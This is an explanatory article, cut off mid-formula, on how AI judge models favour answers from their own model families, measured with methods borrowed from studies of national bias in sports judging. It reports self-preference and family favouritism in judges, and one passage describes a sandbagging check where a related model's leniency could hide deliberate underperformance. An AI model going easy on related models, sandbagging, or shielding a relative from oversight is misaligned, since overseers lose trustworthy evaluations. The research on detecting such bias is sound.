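# In-group favouritism when AI models grade other AI systems

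## AI judges and what counts as favouritism

A judge model is a language model that grades or compares model outputs. Researchers and developers use judge models because open requests ("write a travel post about Hawaii") have no answer key, and because human graders are slow and expensive. The firms that build judge models also build many of the models being graded, so a judge often grades its own answers or those of a closely related model. In-group favouritism is the extra credit a judge gives related models beyond what their answers deserve. Related models may share a developer, training or a language. The extra credit is hard to measure because a related model's answers may be good.

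### How a judge model works

A program combines a user's prompt, one or more answers from candidate models (the models under review), and grading instructions into one text. The text usually doesn't name the candidates. The judge replies to it as it would to any other request, and the program extracts the verdict from the reply. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) prints its grading instructions in full. The judge must be impartial, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and disregard the length of the answers. It then writes a short explanation and ends with a code that the program can find.

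AI judges give verdicts in several formats. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4, an OpenAI model, judged two models' answers about how the US Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. It chose the answer with three clear illustrations over the other, which was a repetitive list. Such verdicts can flip when the two answers swap places, so careful researchers run each pair in both orders. Comparing many candidates also takes many verdicts, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates.

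A judge needs to see only one answer at a time to give a numeric score. In *RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), models guessed the central idea of a hidden research paper by asking yes-or-no questions, and three judge models then scored each guess from 1 to 10 on how much of the idea it had recovered. Scores are easy to collect, but one judge may give a 7 to an answer that another would give a 5.

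Rubrics break grading into small yes-or-no questions, called items. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses the item "No commas", taken from a test of instruction-following. The judge only has to decide whether the answer obeyed. A few lines of code can check this too, which reveals any mistake by the judge. Other items leave room for opinion. HealthBench, a benchmark for medical chat assistants, has 48,562 distinct items across 5,000 conversations, including some about tone. Some items are negative, meaning that an answer loses points for meeting them.

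Studies combine grading formats such as scoring and ranking. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) gave each judge eight answers to a physician's question together and had it score every answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria, then rank all eight without ties.

AI judges are appealing because their verdicts often match people's. In a study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts on the first round of questions matched those of human experts 85% of the time, excluding ties, while the experts matched one another 81% of the time. A judge can agree with people this often and still favour particular candidates, because many comparisons have a clear winner and a small bias changes the verdict only in close ones.

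### What people do with the verdicts

AI judges are most visibly used to rank models on leaderboards, which average the judge's verdicts over many prompts. The resulting scores are close together. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports a median gap of 1.09 percentage points between neighbours in a snapshot of the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard for chat models. A judge that favoured some models by a few points could therefore change the order.

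Developers also use judges' verdicts to train models. They use them to select preference data, which are pairs of answers with a label for the better one, and a later model learns from those labels. In reinforcement learning, the verdict can serve as the reward, a score for each answer that the model is trained to increase. Pombal and colleagues warn of a loop in which a model gets better by its own standards without getting better at the task. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) add two other uses of AI judges in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*: self-refinement, where a model revises its draft in response to a model's critique, and the oversight of AI systems.

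Grading within a model family is easiest to find in oversight. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the developer Anthropic's description of a check for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,000 transcripts from versions of its relative Claude Opus 4.6, and a researcher followed up by hand on those with suspicious scores. Because the researcher started from the transcripts the grader had flagged, any undue leniency towards a relative would have left little to find.

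### Which models count as related

Self-preference is a judge's excess favour towards its own outputs. After the judge itself, its closest relatives are the other models in its family, meaning those that one developer releases under one line, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma. Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 3 12B, which differ in size, clearly belong to the same family. The relationship between GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4 is less clear. Gao and colleagues treated them as relatives because OpenAI makes both, although GPT-OSS-120B is open-weight and GPT-5.4 is proprietary.

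Training lineage is a link between models that share weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or between a model and one trained on its outputs. The second practice, distillation, also happens between companies, so two models with different makers and names can still be related. Pombal and colleagues think most models are probably related in this way to some degree, and they call measuring it an open question. A study that compares how a judge grades related and supposedly unrelated models will understate favouritism if the second group is distantly related to the judge and the judge favours it a little too.

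Language could also define an in-group. A judge trained mostly on Chinese text might favour answers in Chinese, or other models trained mostly on Chinese text. This grouping differs from grouping by model family, since a single model can answer in dozens of languages.

Researchers have also begun to test for looser ties. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) examines models that share a way of producing text. Most language models write from left to right, whereas a diffusion model fills in and revises many positions at once. The analysis uses separate terms for a judge's own outputs and those of other models of the same type, so that self-preference is not counted as group preference. Below, "related judge" means one that shares a family, a training lineage or another stated tie with the candidate.

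### Quality, leniency and favour

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, describe self-bias as a systematic tendency to score one's own outputs above equally good outputs from other models, where a reliable independent judge decides what is equally good. The same idea extends to relatives. In its simplest form, a mark is a sum:

mark = quality of the answer + leniency of the judge + favour towards this candidate + chance

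Leniency is a judge's tendency to mark every candidate high or low. Favouritism is a judge's systematic tendency to give related candidates higher marks than their quality and the judge's leniency explain. To isolate favouritism, a researcher needs a measure of quality, such as a reference score from human raters or from a program that checks the answer, and the judge's marks for unrelated candidates.

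A judge's general leniency can easily be larger than its favouritism. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the Gemma judge marked unrelated models about 1.2 points higher than the average of the two other judges on a ten-point scale, and the related Gemma model 1.5 points higher. Only the 0.3-point difference is favouritism, so an estimate based on the judge's marks for Gemma alone would have overstated it fivefold.

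The fact that a judge ranks its own family first does not prove favouritism. Suppose a judge from family A gives average scores of 8 to A's model, 6 to B's and 5 to C's. The table compares these scores with four sets of scores that unrelated judges could have given the same answers. We assume that the unrelated judges are accurate on average, apart from leniency.

| Other judges' marks for A, B and C | Excess for A | Excess for B and C | Reading |
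|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 6, 5 | 0 | 0 | A's answers are better |
| 7, 5, 4 | +1 | +1 | The judge is lenient to everyone |
| 6, 6, 5 | +2 | 0 | The judge favours A by two points |
| 9, 6, 5 | −1 | 0 | The judge is hard on its own family |

The judge's three marks are identical in every row.

It is just as easy to miss favouritism, because weak answers can hide it. The Qwen judge in *RE-SEARCH* ranked its relative last of six models. But it scored unrelated models about 0.9 points lower than the other judges did, and Qwen only about 0.7 points lower, which leaves 0.17 points of favouritism.

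In current frontier models too, how often a judge prefers its own answers can differ from how much it favours them. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above a rival's in 99.4% of the comparisons it judged, but the outside judges also ranked it first. In a list of eight, it ranked its answers 0.97 places higher than they did. Qwen 3.5 122B preferred its own answer in only 30.2% of the comparisons it judged, yet it ranked its answers 0.73 places higher than the outside judges did. The outside judges were other models, whose shared preferences may not match medical quality, and the physicians' review that could check this was still incomplete.

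Awuni and colleagues found that a naive measure of favouritism mostly reflected the quality of the candidates. It scored each family by how much more its judge supported its own family than the others, and across four families this score had a correlation of 0.95 with the candidates' strength. By this measure, Qwen seemed heavily biased (0.160) and Yi, a family from the Chinese company 01.AI, seemed unbiased (−0.004). When they instead held the candidate fixed and compared judges, both families scored 0.076.

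Some of a judge's preference for its own work is justified. Chen and colleagues call the preference legitimate when the judge's own answer is better and harmful when it is worse. They used tasks with known solutions and looked at cases where exactly one of two answers was right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on a set of mathematics problems, that choice was correct about 97% of the time.

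Even a harmful verdict may not be favouritism. A judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to grade it, and may pick its own wrong answer almost at random. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a judge as showing favouritism only if it favours its own inferior answer more often than it favours a similarly inferior answer from another model. This stricter definition seems better because it separates favouritism from confusion.

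### From self-preference to family preference

Zheng and colleagues raised the question of favouritism in 2023 under the name "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology. Relative to human voters, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some models other than themselves. Because the data were limited and the differences small, the team drew no conclusion. Later reports were firmer. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), for example, found significant self-preference in GPT-4, although Roytburg and colleagues point out that early tests often could not distinguish bias from a judge's correct view that its answer was better. Leaving the judge out of the ranking, or never letting it grade its own work, would be enough if self-preference were the only problem. But Spiliopoulou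 and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also overrated other models of their own families. Awuni and colleagues then built a panel in which no judge graded its own output, and each of the four families still drew more support from its own judge than from the other three, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Those were open-weight models from 2024, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones.

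Sports researchers faced the same problem with judges who have ties to competitors. In figure skating, gymnastics and diving, judges sometimes mark athletes from their own country, and a high mark can reflect a fine performance, a generous judge or national loyalty. The researchers therefore estimated a compatriot premium, which is how much higher a judge marks an athlete from the same country than the other judges mark the same performance.

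## How compatriot bias is measured in sport

Results in figure skating, ski jumping and gymnastics often show which judge gave which mark, so researchers can estimate the compatriot premium from published scores. Recent studies mostly use regression, a statistical method that fits one equation to thousands of marks.

### The standard regression

The equation splits each mark into four parts:

mark = premium × same-nation indicator + performance effect + judge effect + error

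The same-nation indicator is 1 if the judge and the athlete come from the same country and 0 otherwise, so the premium enters only the marks that judges give their compatriots. The performance effect is a separate number for every jump, run or routine, and it captures whatever moves all the judges' marks together, such as a fall, a difficult trick or a noisy home crowd. The judge effect is the judge's leniency. The error is the remainder, mostly honest disagreement, and it can be large. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) reproduces a freeski score sheet on which five judges gave the same run 70, 72, 76, 70 and 75 points out of 100.

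A better run raises all the judges' marks and leaves the differences between them unchanged. The regression estimates the premium from those differences alone, so nobody has to measure the quality of the run. Here is an invented event with five judges and three skiers, in which judges 2 to 5 come from countries with no skier competing.

| Skier | French judge | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 | Average of judges 2 to 5 | French judge's gap |
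|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 90 | 87 | 86 | 88 | 87 | 87 | +3 |
| Canadian | 80 | 78 | 77 | 79 | 78 | 78 | +2 |
| Swiss | 84 | 84 | 83 | 84 | 85 | 84 | 0 |

The French judge marked her compatriot 3 points above the average of the other four judges. Some of that is leniency, since she also marked the other two skiers an average of 1 point above her colleagues. The premium is 3 − 1 = 2 points, and a regression on the fifteen marks gives the same figure. If the French skier had done better and all five judges had marked the run 5 points higher, the premium would still be 2.

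The table uses a leave-one-judge-out comparison, which sets the French judge's marks against the average of the other four judges. Including her own marks in the average would partly compare her with herself and reduce the premium to 1.6 points.

The premium is measured against the other judges' marks, which may be wrong. If the French judge had spotted a difficult trick that her colleagues missed, her higher mark would be right but would still count towards the premium. Such cases cancel out over thousands of marks, unless judges regularly see more in their compatriots' performances. The other judges may also change their marks because she is on the panel. If each of them had added a point for the French skier as a courtesy to her, the skier would have gained, but the estimated premium would have fallen from 2 points to 1.

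Studies often make the mistake of leaving out the judge effect, which accounts for differences in leniency between judges. In *National bias in international sports judging*, Braeunig (2025) reviewed 68 works on the subject. Of the 34 that tested whether judges favour compatriots, half did not control for leniency. The better regression studies found a compatriot premium in every sport they covered, though not in every branch of gymnastics.

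### Figure skating and ski jumping

*Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (Zitzewitz, 2006) found that judges in both figure skating and ski jumping gave higher marks to athletes from their own country. A follow-up, *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2012), put this compatriot premium in skating at 0.45 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of the judges' marks for one performance. A bias of this size is detectable in only 20 to 25 performances. Across the studies that Braeunig could compare, the premium ranged from 13% to 50% of that spread.

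In skating, judges from other countries also gave higher marks to a skater with a compatriot on the panel. Each added only about a third as much as the compatriot did, but because there were many more of them, they supplied 70 to 75% of the skater's total benefit. Zitzewitz saw this as evidence of vote trading, in which judges support one another's athletes. In ski jumping, the other four judges lowered their marks slightly, which left the jumper no better or worse off, according to Zitzewitz (2014), *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*. The standard regression cannot detect either reaction, because the performance effect absorbs anything the other judges do in common, so the compatriot premium it estimates understates the skater's advantage and overstates the jumper's.

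Zitzewitz linked the contrast to judges' careers. National federations chose the skating judges and tended to pick those with the largest past premiums, while the international ski federation chose the ski jumping judges and picked those with the smallest. Ski jumping judges who hoped to work at the Olympics therefore had a reason to be fair at lesser events. Ski jumping judges did show less bias at those events, while skating judges showed more. But central selection doesn't remove the premium. The ski federation also appoints freeski judges, and Krumer and colleagues found that they significantly favoured compatriots until the federation began dropping each run's highest and lowest marks.

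After a judging scandal at the 2002 Olympics, the International Skating Union (ISU) stopped revealing which judge gave which mark, so researchers could no longer run the standard regression. Zitzewitz instead compared each skater's scores at events with and without a compatriot on the panel. This difference combines the compatriot's favouritism with the other judges' reactions to it. The combined effect was about 20% larger after the marks became anonymous, but the increase was not statistically significant.

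This comparison would be misleading if skaters skated better when a compatriot was judging. Zitzewitz therefore checked the parts of the score that judges do not control: the points for a program's difficulty and the deductions for obvious faults such as falls. Neither changed in the skater's favour. Zitzewitz also checked a factor that should make no difference, and found that skaters did not score higher when they shared an initial with more of the judges.

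Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2022), in *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, analysed a much larger set of ski jumping data, with 76,775 marks from 203 competitions between 2010 and 2017. Instruments measure the length of a jump, and five judges mark its style. The judges again favoured compatriots, but the size of the bias varied by country. Science Norway's *Ski jumping judges favour contestants from their own nations* reports that Russian judges gave compatriots an extra 0.22 points, when the marks for a single jump had a standard deviation of 0.3. Among the twelve countries with the most data, only Norwegian and Finnish judges showed no favouritism. The bias was larger among judges from countries with more perceived corruption.

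Unlike Zitzewitz, Krumer and colleagues did not find that the other judges reacted when an athlete's compatriot was on the panel. They argue that the reaction becomes much weaker once the analysis accounts for athletes competing at home. The finding of a compatriot premium has therefore held up better than the finding that other judges cancel it out, which makes sense because only the premium can be measured within a single performance.

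### When judging error depends on quality

A premium of 0.1 points can be trivial or serious, depending on how accurately judges usually mark. Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*, found that judges are much more accurate when routines are good. In men's artistic gymnastics, the standard deviation of their errors was 0.31 points for a routine worth 7.0 out of 10, 0.15 for one worth 9.0, and only 0.09 for one worth 9.5. Heiniger and Mercier therefore measured leniency and favouritism in multiples of the typical error at each level:

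mark = quality + (leniency + premium × same-nation indicator) × typical error at that quality + error

In men's artistic gymnastics, the premium was 0.43 times the typical error, or about 0.13 points for a routine worth 7.0 and 0.04 for one worth 9.5. Among the top eight finalists it rose to 0.68 times the typical error, or about 0.06 points at 9.5. The best gymnasts could therefore receive a bonus that was smaller in points but larger relative to the typical error, and small differences matter most at that level. The premium was 0.28 times the typical error in women's artistic gymnastics, 0.34 in rhythmic and 0.25 in aerobic. Trampoline and acrobatic gymnastics showed none.

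Because too few video reviews were available, Heiniger and Mercier used the panel's median mark as the true quality of a performance. This works if most judges on the panel are good. But they warn that a judge who appears biased may only have disagreed with the panel, especially if they marked just one or two compatriots.

### A premium for compatriots and a penalty for rivals

The ISU ended anonymous judging in 2016. For *Taste or Strategy?*, Liu and Shen (2026) collected the marks from the next ten seasons, covering 172 competitions and 23,254 performances. The data contain 206,983 judge-performance pairs from 620 judges representing 59 national federations.

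Skating judges give many small marks for jumps, spins and the overall program. Liu and Shen used each judge's marks to calculate the total score a skater would have received if every judge had given the same marks. They then expressed that total as a percentage of a top score from the same season and type of event. On this scale, the compatriot premium was 1.73 percent. If the top score was 200 points, a judge added about 3.5 points to her own total for a compatriot.

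The premium was largest where the marks are most subjective. It was about twice as large in ice dance as in the men's and women's events, and within the singles events it was larger for step sequences than for jumps or spins. It also fell over time, from an average of 2.43 percent in the first two seasons to 1.44 percent in the last five. The declines coincided with suspensions of biased judges and closer statistical checks on marks, which suggests that judges can partly control the premium. The scoring rules also changed during this period, so the suspensions and checks may not fully explain the declines.

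Judges can also help a compatriot by marking down her rivals. To look for this, Liu and Shen added a second indicator to the regression. It equals 1 when the skater comes from a different federation and starts within three places of one of the judge's compatriots. They used start order rather than final rankings because a judge who marks down a rival also changes who finishes next to whom. Start order is only a rough guide to rivalry, so the estimate is probably too small.

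The average penalty was 0.12 percent of the scale, about a fourteenth of the premium. It was 0.20 percent in the free skate, the longer second part of a competition, where the leaders skate last and neighbours in the start order really are close rivals. A skater has at most one compatriot on the panel but may face several judges whose own compatriots are close rivals. In the free skate, three or four such judges would together cancel 36 to 48 percent of what a compatriot adds.

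Earlier evidence for a rival penalty was mixed. Heiniger and Mercier found no significant penalty in gymnastics, where they defined rivals by final rank. In Braeunig's review, three of six studies found a penalty, but only one of those controlled for leniency. Liu and Shen's result is more convincing because their sample is much larger and their definition of a rival avoids circularity, but it may not apply outside skating.

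### Taste, information or strategy

A judge might give a compatriot a premium for any of three reasons. The two may have learned to value the same style, so the judge sincerely prefers the performance. The judge may have watched the compatriot at home and know better how good she is, and a cautious judge may mark unfamiliar skaters down because their quality is less certain. Or the judge may be trying to improve the compatriot's placing. All three reasons make the same-nation term positive, and more data of the same kind would not separate them.

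Liu and Shen separated them partly by using the start order. At some competitions, mostly junior ones, a random draw sets the skating order for the opening part. The premium at these events averaged 1.64 percent, with 1.99 percent for a compatriot who skated first and 1.29 percent for one who skated last.

A strategic judge could produce this decline. When her compatriot skates early, she doesn't know what score the skater will need, so she may add a generous margin. By the end she knows the scores to beat and can add just enough, or nothing if a better placing is out of reach. Shared taste should not depend on the random draw for skating order, and Liu and Shen assume the same of familiarity. On that assumption, taste and familiarity together can explain at most the 1.29 percent premium that the last skater receives, which leaves at least a fifth of the average premium unexplained. The strategic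 share could be much larger, since a judge may also favour the last skater on purpose.

The assumption about familiarity could be wrong. Early in an event, a judge has few performances to compare and may rely more on what she already knows about her compatriot. Some of the decline would then occur because judges have more performances to compare later on, and the bound would overstate the role of strategy.

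The rival penalty is harder to explain innocently. In free skates, judges marked down rivals who skated later by 0.26 percent while their compatriot was still in contention, but by practically nothing once the compatriot was out of contention. A judge's dislike of a rival's style should not depend on the compatriot's ranking.

Judges also seemed to respond to one another. Between 2018 and 2022, the premium in free skates was 0.42 percentage points higher when every close rival still to skate had a compatriot on the panel than when none did. Liu and Shen found no significant such response in later seasons. Overall, there is good evidence that some of the favouritism was strategic, but it does not show how much.

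### Comparing panels and naming judges

Researchers cannot use the standard regression to test whether judges favour their colleagues' compatriots, because it compares judges within one performance. Whether a skater has a compatriot on the panel does not vary within a performance, so the performance effect absorbs it. Researchers instead have to compare how different panels mark the same skater, as Zitzewitz did with the anonymous marks.

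Liu and Shen warn that such comparisons can mistake improvement for favouritism. As a skater gets better, her federation may earn the right to send a judge to major events and be keener to send one to other events. Her scores then rise just as compatriot judges start to appear on her panels. In a regression without extra controls, judges seemed to add 0.27 percent for a skater from a fellow judge's country. After Liu and Shen controlled for signs of quality such as past championship placings and choreographers, the estimate halved and was no longer statistically significant. Only the marks for overall presentation still showed a clear effect. This weakens the case for widespread vote trading in recent seasons, though judges may have behaved differently before the 2002 scandal.

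Another problem is that favouritism can vary between events. A regression then reports a weighted average of the different effects, and comparisons across panels can give some of them negative weights, so stronger favouritism can lower the estimate. Liu and Shen found negative weights for 18% of the observations behind the colleague effect. Negative weights nearly disappeared at the Olympics and major championships, where the ISU draws federations at random and the chosen federations then nominate judges. The standard regression had no negative weights.

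The same method can estimate a premium for each judge, but Liu and Shen declined to rank the judges or to publish a list of biased ones. A judge who has marked few compatriots has an unstable estimate and could top the ranking by chance. A list based on statistical significance would instead mostly catch judges from large federations who sit on many panels. Sixty judges passed a strict test for a positive premium and none had a significant negative one, so the bias is clearly common, which is a much safer conclusion than any about which judges are worst.

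Heiniger and Mercier were less cautious. They found gymnastics judges whose estimated bias was two to three times an average judge's typical error, and wrote that these judges should probably be barred. But they also warned about judges who merely disagree with the panel, so a review of the recorded routines should come before any ban.

### What carries over to AI judges

The central idea also works well for AI judges. Several models can grade the same answer, so an answer effect can control for quality, as a performance effect does in sport. The comparison is cleaner than in sport because every judge receives identical text. A researcher can also have every judge grade every answer. This fully crossed design avoids the problems of comparing different panels.

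Some statistical assumptions need checking. The standard regression treats leniency as a fixed number of points, but a judge that gives most answers 9 out of 10 has little room to raise the scores of those it favours. The accuracy of judge models may also vary with the quality of the answer, as the accuracy of gymnastics judges varies with the quality of the performance.

The number of judges is a bigger difference. Liu and Shen could average over many judges from the same country, whereas a study of AI judges may include only one from each model family. If the Qwen judge favours Qwen models, that may be a trait of the family or a quirk of that one judge. Adding a second Qwen judge of a different size would help show which.

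AI judges lack much of what makes sports judges strategic. Sports judges know who is performing, but the text given to a judge model usually doesn't name the candidate, so any favour must come from something in the answer itself, such as its style or reasoning. Judge models also have no federation to please and no Olympic assignment to win, though a developer could still choose a judge that happens to favour its products. A judge model that scores one answer at a time doesn't know the standings, so it has no basis for marking down a close rival. Shared taste and familiarity are therefore more plausible explanations for an AI judge's favouritism than strategy.

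A rival penalty can still appear as a side effect of the grading format. When a judge ranks eight answers, moving a related model's answer up one place moves another answer down, so the ranking alone can't show whether the judge favoured one or penalised the other. Scoring each answer separately makes it possible to tell.

Judge models that work separately can't trade votes or correct one another's bias, but several on a panel may still have learned to favour the same style. If so, they will all overrate answers written in that style. The answer effect will include this shared error as if it were quality, and the estimated premium will be too small.

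## Comparing judges on the same answers

When every judge grades every candidate, the average verdicts form a grid with one row per judge and one column per candidate. A researcher can split each cell of the grid into four parts:

P(j,c) = mean + judge effect + candidate effect + interaction

P(j,c) is judge j's average verdict on candidate c, and the mean is the average of the whole grid. The judge effect measures how lenient the judge is. The candidate effect is how far the candidate's average across all judges is above or below the mean, and it serves as the panel's estimate of the candidate's quality. The interaction is the extra credit a particular judge gives a particular candidate after accounting for these effects. In-group favouritism appears as positive interactions where judge and candidate share a family.

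Each effect is a difference from an average, so the judge effects sum to zero, as do the candidate effects. The interactions sum to zero along every row and column.

### Reading the grid by row and by column

Awuni and colleagues filled such a grid with pairwise comparisons between four model families. A candidate's support is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and P(j,c) is the average support that judge j gives candidate c.

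The naive score stays within one row. It takes a judge's support for its own family and subtracts the same judge's average support for the other three families. The mean and the judge effect cancel, but the candidate effect does not. Because the four candidate effects sum to zero, the other three average minus one third of the family's own effect. The same holds for the interactions, so the subtraction leaves

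naive score = 4/3 × (candidate effect + interaction)

A strong family makes its judge look biased, and a weak family makes its judge look fair.

The same-family lift stays within one column. It takes the support a family gets from its own judge and subtracts the average support the same family gets from the other three judges. Now the mean and the candidate effect cancel:

lift = 4/3 × (judge effect + interaction)

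In pairwise comparisons, a judge gives out exactly one unit of support each time, so its support for the four families sums to 2.00 and it cannot be lenient to all of them. The judge effect is therefore zero, and the lift is exactly four thirds of the interaction.

This column comparison applies sport's leave-one-judge-out comparison to answers instead of performances. According to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, keeping the judge in the baseline shrinks its gap from the panel to (n − 1)/n of the true value, where n is the number of judges. With four judges, that would cut the lift to three quarters of its true value, leaving only the interaction.

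### A panel of four families

Awuni and colleagues took one judge each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families, using the larger of two model sizes for the main analysis. They collected 200 prompts from three public test sets of open-ended requests and dropped six because at least one candidate's answer was unusable. Each judge compared all six possible pairs of families in both orders, which gives 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. After the team averaged the two orders, every cell of the grid held the same number of observations, 582. They also tried a fifth family, Falcon, which declared a tie in 88.5% of the comparisons it judged, but excluded it under rules they had set before calculating any lifts.

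The table shows both ways of reading the grid. The averages in the third column follow from the rule that each judge's support sums to 2.00.

| Family | Own judge's support for it | Own judge's average support for the other three | Naive score | Other judges' average support for it | Lift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.459 | 0.084 (0.056 to 0.111) |
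| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.102) |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.103) |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.056 | 0.509 | 0.034 (0.007 to 0.060) |

(Llama's lift differs from the gap between its printed cells by 0.001 because of rounding.)

The naive score can differ between judges that favour their own families equally, as it does for Qwen and Yi. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620, which is the sum of a mean of 0.500, a judge effect of zero, a candidate effect of 0.063 and an interaction of 0.057. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497, which is 0.500 − 0.060 + 0.057. The interaction is the same for both, and their naive scores differ by 0.164 only because all four judges rated Qwen's answers highly and none rated Yi's highly.

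On average, a family got 6.7 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others. To see whether chance could produce this, Awuni and colleagues ran a permutation test, which shuffles the judges' labels within each prompt and recalculates the result. After a shuffle, the "Qwen judge" label could be on any of the four judges, so it no longer reflects a real family tie. Out of 5,000 shuffles, at most one matched the observed average (p = 0.0002). The shuffles also showed that the naive score is biased, because an unbiased measure would have averaged zero across them, while Qwen's naive score averaged +0.084 and Yi's −0.080.

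The team estimated the margin of error with a bootstrap, redrawing the 194 prompts at random 2,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculating the average lift each time. The 95% interval ran from 0.053 to 0.084. Controlling for quality with human labels did not shrink the effect.

The interval describes what would happen with other prompts but the same four judges. The evidence on what would happen with other judges is much weaker. When the team instead shuffled the family labels as a whole, the observed result exceeded 96.2% of the shuffled results (p = 0.038). Four families allow few distinct shuffles, so a test of this kind could hardly have given stronger evidence.

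The size of the lift also depended on choices in the analysis. The team tried 72 variants, changing how they treated ties, where the prompts came from and how large the judges were. The average lift was positive in every variant but ranged from 0.039 to 0.231. It was lowest with prompts from WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. With the smaller judges, it was 0.046 in the main setup and 0.066 when the team ran them at higher numerical precision on fewer prompts.

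### Leaving a judge out of the whole analysis

In this literature, "leave one judge out" can also mean rerunning the entire analysis without one judge to see whether the result depends on that judge. The leave-one-judge-out comparison keeps every judge in the study and excludes a judge only from the baseline for that judge's own marks.

When Awuni and colleagues removed the Qwen judge, the average lift fell from 0.067 to 0.037. Removing any other judge raised it to between 0.071 and 0.091. The Qwen judge therefore seems to account for nearly half of the effect, which is odd because its lift was no larger than Yi's.

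This happens because removing a judge lets candidate quality affect the result. The average lift compares the own-family cells with all the other cells. In the full grid, each family's answers appear once among the own-family cells and three times among the others, so quality cancels out. Without the Qwen judge, Qwen's strong answers appear only among the other cells, which lowers the average lift. Removing the Yi judge raises it to 0.091, the highest figure, because Yi's answers were weak.

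Comparing judges column by column avoids this. I used the published cells to calculate the average lift of the three remaining families that way. It is about 0.063 without the Qwen judge, and between about 0.06 and 0.08 whichever judge is removed. The result does not depend on any single judge, and the fall to 0.037 should not count as evidence that it does.

### Relatives and leniency in the baseline

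Panels often include several judges from one family. If two of them favour the same candidate, each one's marks raise the baseline for the other, so both look less biased than they are.

In a medical study by Ansari and colleagues, eight models, two from each of four developers, answered the same questions. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question. Every answer therefore had one judge that had written it, one other judge from the same developer and six from other developers. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the seven other judges did. They also ranked the two answers from their own developer's models 1.27 places higher than the six judges from other developers did.

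Let S be the number of places by which a judge raises its own answer relative to the outsiders, and B the number by which a sibling raises it. The sibling is one of the seven judges in the baseline for the 1.22 figure, so it lifts that baseline by B/7:

S − B/7 = 1.22

(S + B)/2 = 1.27

The solution is about 1.39 places for self-preference and 1.16 for the sibling. Leaving siblings in the baseline understated self-preference by about 0.17 places. On average, judges favoured their sibling more than four fifths as much as they favoured themselves. Ansari and colleagues caution that their family figure cannot separate self-preference from favouritism towards siblings, since it includes each judge's verdicts on its own answers. Combining the two averages does separate them for the panel as a whole, though not for individual judges. This is evidence of family favouritism in models much newer than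 those Awuni and colleagues tested.

Numeric scores need one more step, because the judge effect remains in the column comparison. That step is to subtract the judge's average gap on unrelated answers, as was done for the French skiing judge. The judge effect can be large. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, estimates that its judges differ in leniency by up to 1.10 logits (units on a log-odds scale), about a third of the range of ability among the models it tests.

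Wang and colleagues at the payments company Visa stopped before this last step. Five models explained which kinds of merchant carry a high risk of fraud, then scored one another's explanations on a ten-point scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own work 0.77 points above the other judges' average, and Grok 4 scored its own 0.71 above. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored themselves about 0.3 below, which the team describes as negative self-evaluation bias. But Claude marked GPT-5.1 down by 0.33 points and itself by 0.31, so it may just be a strict judge. Gemini and Grok also scored several other models generously. The figures therefore mix leniency with self-preference and aren't comparable with a lift.

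### When order decides the verdict

Each pair is shown in both orders to account for position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. A verdict counts as reversed if the judge names a different winner after the swap.

In Awuni and colleagues' panel, 55.4% of verdicts reversed. The rate was 78.8% for the Gemma judge, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen.

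Some reversals are ordinary inconsistency. Suppose a judge really prefers one answer but is unreliable, and chooses it with probability p each time, whatever the order. The verdict reverses when the judge chooses the preferred answer once and the other answer once, which happens with probability

2p(1 − p)

Under this simple model, the chance of a reversal is at most 50%. It reaches that level when the judge chooses at random (p = 0.5), and any real preference lowers it. Carelessness alone therefore cannot explain a judge that reverses more than half the time.

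Following position is the obvious candidate. A judge that always picks the first answer names a different winner after every swap, so all its verdicts reverse. If it picks the first answer with probability q and ignores the content, the rate is

q² + (1 − q)²

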